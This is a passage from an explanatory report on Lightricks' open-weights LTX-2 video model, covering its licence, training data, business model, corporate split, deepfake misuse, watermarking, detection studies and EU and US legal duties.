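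The critics have the better argument about the name. Every benefit that Johnson and Farbman describe comes from downloadable weights and a licence to modify them, which "open weights" already conveys. Calling the model open source only adds the suggestion that any business can use it for free. Farbman uses a more careful phrase in his own article, "an open-weights model with commercial licensing".

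### What happened to the datasets

Press reports differed on whether Lightricks had already released the datasets it mentioned in October 2025. Open Source For You's *Lightricks Launches LTX-2 to Democratise 4K AI Video Production* reported that it had. AI News' *Open source AI video from Lightricks offers 4K, sound and faster rendering* (2025) described their release as still to come, alongside the weights and tools. It also reported that Lightricks used this to distinguish "truly open-source" from mere "open access".

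The January release did not include the training data, and there is no sign that it appeared later. Lightricks may have meant small example sets for fine-tuning, which would be useful but would not show how it trained LTX-2. LTX-2 counts as open access by the standard AI News reported.

Lightricks might not have been able to publish the full collection, because a company that licenses stock footage for training usually has no right to release that footage to the public. Lightricks could still have published a description of its sources, which is all the OSI asks for.

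#### Where the training video came from

According to AI News, Lightricks trained the 13-billion-parameter LTX-Video on licensed material from the picture agencies Getty and Shutterstock. The article presents this as an advantage for customers worried about copyright. daily.dev makes the same claim about LTX-2's training data. This is plausible, because HaCohen and colleagues describe that data as a subset of the data for LTX-Video.

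In August 2026, Farbman explained to Globes why training costs so much and spoke of "huge amounts of video from the internet", which is an unlikely way to describe a licensed stock library. He may have been speaking loosely, or about newer models, since LTX-2.5 used a larger dataset. Lightricks most likely combines licensed footage with video from the web, but no published document gives the proportions.

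A customer who chooses LTX-2 because of its licensed data is therefore relying on press reports, which the licence does not back up. Lightricks gives no warranty that the model doesn't infringe other people's rights, and it makes users responsible for what they generate. If a user sues anyone claiming that LTX-2 or its output infringes the user's own rights, the licence ends on the day the lawsuit is filed. A film-maker who used LTX-2 and recognized her own footage in its clips would have to give up the model to sue.

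### How a free model is supposed to earn money

Most video companies charge for access, so they must pay for the processors that make each clip. LTX wants to earn mainly from licences, and its customers usually run the model on their own hardware, at their own expense. The company describes free use as a way to spread the model, "the top of the funnel, not the product being sold". A start-up can build its whole product around LTX-2 without paying until its revenue reaches $10 million, and by then switching to another model would be expensive.

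Fees depend on the customer. Farbman told Globes that an online video service might pay a share of the revenue it earns with the model, while an animation company might pay according to how much it produces. LTX also offers a fixed price. Paying customers get direct help from LTX's engineers and, according to LTX, own their fine-tuned models "entirely", which the free licence does not allow.

Farbman gave a further reason to The Information, a technology news site, after OpenAI decided to shut down Sora. He said video models rarely produce what a user wants on the first attempt, so people make many versions and per-video fees add up. The site put the price of one minute of video from companies such as xAI, Google and Runway at between a few dollars and more than $10. At $10 a minute, a one-minute film that takes 20 attempts costs $200. Someone who runs LTX-2 at home pays only for electricity,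 and a service that shares its revenue with LTX pays when its customers do, not for every failed attempt. Customers who use LTX's API or choose a licence with a fee per clip don't get this advantage.

This plan has to cover the $50 million a year that LTX spends on training. If licensees paid an average of 5 percent (an invented figure) of their revenue from generated video, that revenue would have to total $1 billion a year. The company's October page lists three users of LTX-2.5: the film company Asteria, the robotics company Markov, and Reactor, which makes interactive worlds. It does not report any licence income.

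#### What 22 million downloads mean

LTX measures its success mostly in downloads. Farbman reported more than 3 million in the first month, and in June 2026 LTX claimed more than 22 million on Hugging Face since January. These figures show strong interest but greatly overstate the number of users, because one person may download several versions and automated services fetch the files repeatedly. *LTX-2.5 render subset* exists because one cloud service copies all of a model's files to its machines. Few of the downloads probably come from companies large enough to owe a fee.

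#### The separation from Facetune

Farbman wrote in early 2026 that LTX had taken no outside money and that the company had built LTX-2 "for $150 million with a few dozen engineers". Calcalist reported that sum as the company's total investment in AI, which is more believable because it would include the earlier models. Training alone costs roughly half the company's reported profit each year.

The company first divided itself into two business units, Facetune and LTX, and announced in June that LTX would become independent. It cut 75 jobs and planned about 25 new ones in AI. Each company will have its own management and board and will raise its own money. Asaf Porat will run Lightricks, which keeps the apps. The split lets investors put money into AI without buying a share of a photo editor, but LTX will no longer be able to rely on the photo editor's profits.

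The split also raises the question of which company licensees are dealing with. By May 2026, Lightricks' *LTX-2 API License Agreement* named LTX Ltd. or LTX Inc. as the other party, but Lightricks Ltd. still issued the licence for the LTX-2.5 weights in August. Until the separation is complete, a company signing a long contract should make sure that the rights to the model will pass to LTX along with the contract.

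## Misuse and safeguards once the weights are public

Lightricks forbids using LTX-2 to impersonate people without their consent and requires users to label its output as machine-made, but it has almost no way to enforce either rule on copies that run offline. Most published evidence of abuse concerns other open models, mainly Alibaba's Wan, and very little concerns LTX-2.

### What a model that speaks makes easier

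The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) notes that a full impersonation often needs a voice and matching lip movements. LTX-2 generates both together, and it can start from a photograph and produce speech from the words in the prompt. A photograph supplies only a face, so imitating a voice well enough that friends would recognize it takes more work, but Lightricks advertises that the model can be trained quickly on a person's appearance and sound.

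A fraudster would mainly want a short clip of a manager or relative asking for money, to send to someone with little time to check. Official warnings so far are mostly about sound alone. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were impersonating senior US officials with text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Nobody seems to have published a count of frauds that used an open video model.

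Sexual imagery of real people doesn't depend on speech, and the evidence of harm is much stronger. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that most of the victims are women and girls, and that many of the perpetrators are minors themselves. They cite a 26,362 percent rise in photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025, reported by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material. The charity found 13 of these videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

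### Which models people misuse

Kamachee and colleagues also tried to find out which open video models people use for sexual content. They counted search results for ten popular model families on six Reddit forums, on the model-sharing site CivitAI and on an archive of CivitAI's models. They compared each family's share of the adult results with its share of the other results.

| Share of adult results / share of other results | Wan 2.x | LTX-Video |
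| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 40.1% / 15.8% | 0.5% / 10.9% |
| Models on CivitAI and the archive | 62.0% / 41.2% | 5.9% / 2.5% |
| Videos on CivitAI | 94.1% / 90.6% | 1.0% / 6.1% |

Wan is far ahead in both CivitAI counts and second on Reddit to Stable Video Diffusion, an older open model. The researchers also list LTX-Video among the models that people use disproportionately for adult content, but only the middle row supports that. In the other two rows, LTX-Video makes up a much smaller share of the adult results than of the other results.

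The study is weak evidence about LTX-2 because the researchers collected the data in autumn 2025, before the LTX-2 weights came out, and LTX-Video, unlike LTX-2, made silent clips. They also counted all adult content, most of which may not show real people, and assumed that this shows which models people use for abuse. The results do show that an open video model can become a standard tool for sexual content within months, and that some models attract far more of this use than others.

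Sites that host models affect how easily people can get them. CivitAI banned models of real people's likenesses in May 2025, after new regulation and pressure from payment companies. Users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for almost five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

### What the licence can enforce

The January licence bans many harmful uses, including harassment, defamation, the exploitation of minors and false information meant to hurt someone. It doesn't mention sexual images of adults, although its bans on impersonation, harassment and illegal use would cover most cases involving real people. The labelling rule applies to any content that users generate and publish, so the animation studio would have to label its cartoon fox advertisement too.

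Lightricks also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", to update the model electronically and to change its output. It can enforce these rights on its own servers, where it can block a prompt or close an account. But a downloaded copy of the weights runs without a connection to Lightricks, so the company can't switch it off or force an update. In the licence, Lightricks asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but older copies keep working.

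Another clause prohibits users from disabling safety features or content filters. There may be little to disable, because neither the technical paper nor the model card describes any filter in the download.

Lightricks' remaining tool against misuse is its contract with users, which it can end after a breach. To do so, it has to learn of the misuse and identify the user, but the contact details it collects for LTX-2.5 downloads do not show who made a particular clip.

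The licence is more useful against businesses. An app built on LTX-2 has a name, an owner and usually a payment provider, and its developer must pass the use restrictions on to customers. Lightricks could also ask Hugging Face to remove a fine-tuned version that breaks the terms. The licence offers less help to a person shown in a fake video, because the contract is between Lightricks and the user. They would probably have to rely on criminal law, privacy law or the rules of the site hosting the video.

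### Watermarks and the controls of hosted services

HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that people could use LTX-2 for "deceptive or manipulative content" and say responsible use requires clear disclosure. They leave authenticity checks and better traceability to future work. Neither their paper nor the model card mentions a watermark or a signed record of a file's origin, so the official code probably produces unmarked files. Even if the software added a mark after generation, users running it on their own computers could turn that step off.

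The paper also reports no tests for misuse and no filtering of sexual material from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed developers' reports and found the same gap for LTX-Video and very little detail for most of its rivals. Lightricks did follow one practice they recommend, a staged release. It offered LTX-2 through an API for over two months before publishing the weights. This gave it a chance to observe misuse, but it has not published anything it learned.

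Companies that host their models can intervene at more points. OpenAI launched Sora 2 with a visible moving watermark, signed origin data in each file, filters on prompts and finished clips, and a consent step for using a person's likeness. Google adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to Veo's output and filters requests. Both companies can also suspend accounts and fix a weak filter for all users at once.

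Controls on closed models have gaps too. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, bought clips from Veo 3.1 and three other closed models through Higgsfield, a paid platform that resells access. Higgsfield's restrictions kept them from making fake official statements, and providers refused six of their other requests. But the finished clips had no visible watermark, so the absence of one doesn't show that a video is real. Controls can also fail on a large scale. Kamachee and colleagues report that in late December 2025 people used the image editor of xAI's Grok to make as many as 7,751 sexualized images an hour.

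### How well people and software recognize the clips

The best evidence concerns LTX-2.3. Shykula and colleagues built a test around videos of one person speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience, a common setting for disinformation. They took 271 real videos and had seven models imitate them, either from a written description or from the first frame. All the clips were five seconds long and silent. An estimated 118 student volunteers judged a sample, and nine detection programs scored the full set.

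The volunteers recognized only 25 percent of the LTX-2.3 clips that started from a picture, the lowest result for any model. They also called 24 percent of the real videos fake, so they were about as likely to suspect one of these clips as a real video. The 25 percent comes from just 107 answers and could easily be off by eight points, so LTX-2.3 may not be harder to spot than Wan 2.2, whose clips they recognized 34 percent of the time.

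Detection software is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real video. Random guessing scores 50 percent. The nine detectors were trained on an older collection of face swaps and similar manipulations, which may explain why many did badly.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach on the same videos in *VAE Rhythm*. Most video models decode several frames from one latent frame, eight for LTX. Frame quality varies with position in the group, but too little for people to notice. The researchers pass a video through another model's VAE, shift the starting frame one step at a time and check whether the reconstruction error repeats at regular intervals. A camera records each frame separately, so real footage normally lacks this pattern.

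| Type of clip | People who recognized it as fake | Nine detectors, average AUROC (range) | Rhythm test, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTX-2.3, from a picture | 25.2% | 72.0% (61.1–83.8) | 60.6% |
| LTX-2.3, from text | 45.4% | 52.5% (41.3–71.4) | 76.5% |
| Wan 2.2, from text | 52.1% | 51.4% (30.4–92.9) | 94.7% |
| Veo 3.1, from text | 47.5% | 40.5% (21.3–76.6) | 57.9% |

The nine detectors did better on the LTX-2.3 clips that fooled people most, so they must be using traces that viewers don't see. The rhythm test, by contrast, does better on clips made from text. Combining methods therefore helps. With the rhythm score added, Sun and colleagues' own trained detector reached 85.2 percent across all the models in the test.

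The rhythm test works less well on LTX than on Wan because the researchers measured the rhythm with Wan's VAE, which groups frames in fours. The 76.5 percent figure is also slightly inflated, because they chose to look for an eight-frame pattern in the LTX clips after seeing the results. The rhythm is weaker in clips that have little movement or are heavily compressed.

Compression weakens other detectors too, and most videos on social media are compressed. *SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 detectors on realistic videos of people generated by eight open models, including LTX-2.3. After strong compression, the detectors' average AUROC fell from 68 percent to 45 percent, which is no better than guessing.

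Retraining detectors helps a great deal. When the same team trained nine detectors further on these videos, seven reached between 96 and 99 percent on uncompressed clips. Some became worse at detecting older kinds of fakes, and one dropped to 57 percent on traditional face manipulations. In another experiment, the researchers trained detectors from scratch on videos from LTX-2.3 and three other models. Seven of the nine then scored 87 percent or more on videos from four models that were not in the training data, one of which also generates sound. Training on newer videos seems to help detectors recognize the output of other generators too, at least before compression.

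#### Sound is the least tested part

None of these tests covers the soundtrack, although speech sets LTX-2 apart from most open models. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight fake-speech detectors on recent synthetic voices, none of them from LTX-2. The best had an equal error rate of 29 percent, meaning it missed 29 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 29 percent of the real recordings. If a newsroom received 1,000 recordings and 50 were fake, that detector would catch about 36 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 275 real recordings.

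Sound and picture together can reveal mistakes that neither shows alone. *PIVOT* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures objects and sounds in a clip and checks them against physical laws. In one fake, a bouncing ball rose to 0.64 metres and later to 0.75, while the gaps between the impacts grew longer. A real ball loses energy, so its bounces should get lower and closer together. The method was right on 72 percent of clips in a test with Veo 3.1 and 70 percent with Seedance 2.0. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to judge the clips directly, was right on 57 and 54 percent. The method needs a visible physical event, so it would be little help with a clip of a person talking at a desk.

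### Who has which legal duties

An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. It is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, according to the European Commission's announcement, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. A company that builds an undressing app on LTX-2 is clearly a target, but the ban's effect on a general model that someone else adapts for this purpose is less clear. That depends largely on whether regulators expect the model's developer to have taken reasonable precautions, and Lightricks has published little to show that it did.

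Article 50 of the AI Act, which started to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers of systems that generate video or sound to mark the output in a form that software can read. The amendment that introduced the nudification ban also appears to have given systems already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to comply. LTX-2 would qualify for that delay, but LTX-2.5 would not, because it came out after 2 August. The Act exempts free and open-source systems from many duties, but not from the marking rules.

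| Who | Main duty |
| --- | --- |
| A company that offers an app or service built on LTX-2 in the EU | Mark the output so that software can detect it, and don't offer nudification |
| Lightricks, for its own apps and API | The same |
| Lightricks, for the downloadable weights | Uncertain, because the marking rule refers to AI systems and a file of weights may not count as one |
| A business or public body that publishes a deepfake | Tell viewers that it is artificial, with lighter rules for obvious art and satire |
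| A private person | No labelling duty under the AI Act for purely personal use, but criminal and privacy law still apply |

The people most likely to make abusive clips at home therefore fall largely outside the AI Act, but other laws are meant to cover them. An EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to share manipulated intimate images without consent. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish such images of identifiable people, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms there must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. These laws also cover images made with offline models, because they apply to the image and the person who shares it rather than to the software.

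### The case for releasing the weights, and the case against

A documentary team with its own copy of LTX-2 could dub an interview with a source in danger without sending the source's face and voice to another company. Users also depend less on whether a company keeps a service running. Lightricks removed LTX-2 from its paid service in August 2026, and OpenAI decided to shut down Sora, but downloaded copies of LTX-2 still work. HaCohen and colleagues hope the technology will also help people who speak less common languages and viewers who need accessible media.

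Open models also help people who build detectors. Leotta and colleagues excluded closed models partly because outsiders cannot reproduce those models' results. Higgsfield's terms forbid Shykula and colleagues from letting anyone train detectors on their closed-model clips. Sun and colleagues used LTX-Video's public VAE, along with three others, to turn real videos into training examples for their detector.

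The main argument against releasing the weights is that nobody can undo it. If OpenAI finds that people are abusing a hosted model, it can change the model that day, whereas Lightricks can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. The benefits go to users and to Lightricks, while much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk, such as a teenager whose classmates could make a fake video from her photograph. Matching speech also makes a fake more persuasive than a silent clip.

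Kamachee and colleagues argue that small obstacles stop many casual users, which counters the defence that withholding LTX-2 would have prevented little because Wan was already available. They compare this to piracy, where one study found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. Their best example from AI is Stable Diffusion, an open image model whose developer filtered adult material out of the training data for version 2. On CivitAI, there were 0.49 adult variants of the first generation for every non-adult variant, compared with 0.20 for the second. The total number of adult variants fell much further, from 37,075 to 186, but part of that drop must be because few people adopted version 2.

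That example also suggests that a developer can publish weights and still make abuse harder. Lightricks could filter the training data, test how easily fine-tuning gets the model to produce sexual content, and report the results, without giving up the privacy or independence that open weights provide. Filtering would not stop someone from faking a video of a politician saying something they never said, because a model that can show an ordinary person speaking can do that too. For that kind of misuse, the choice between open and closed weights matters more, and that choice depends on how much LTX-2 adds to what people could already do with other tools, which no study has measured.
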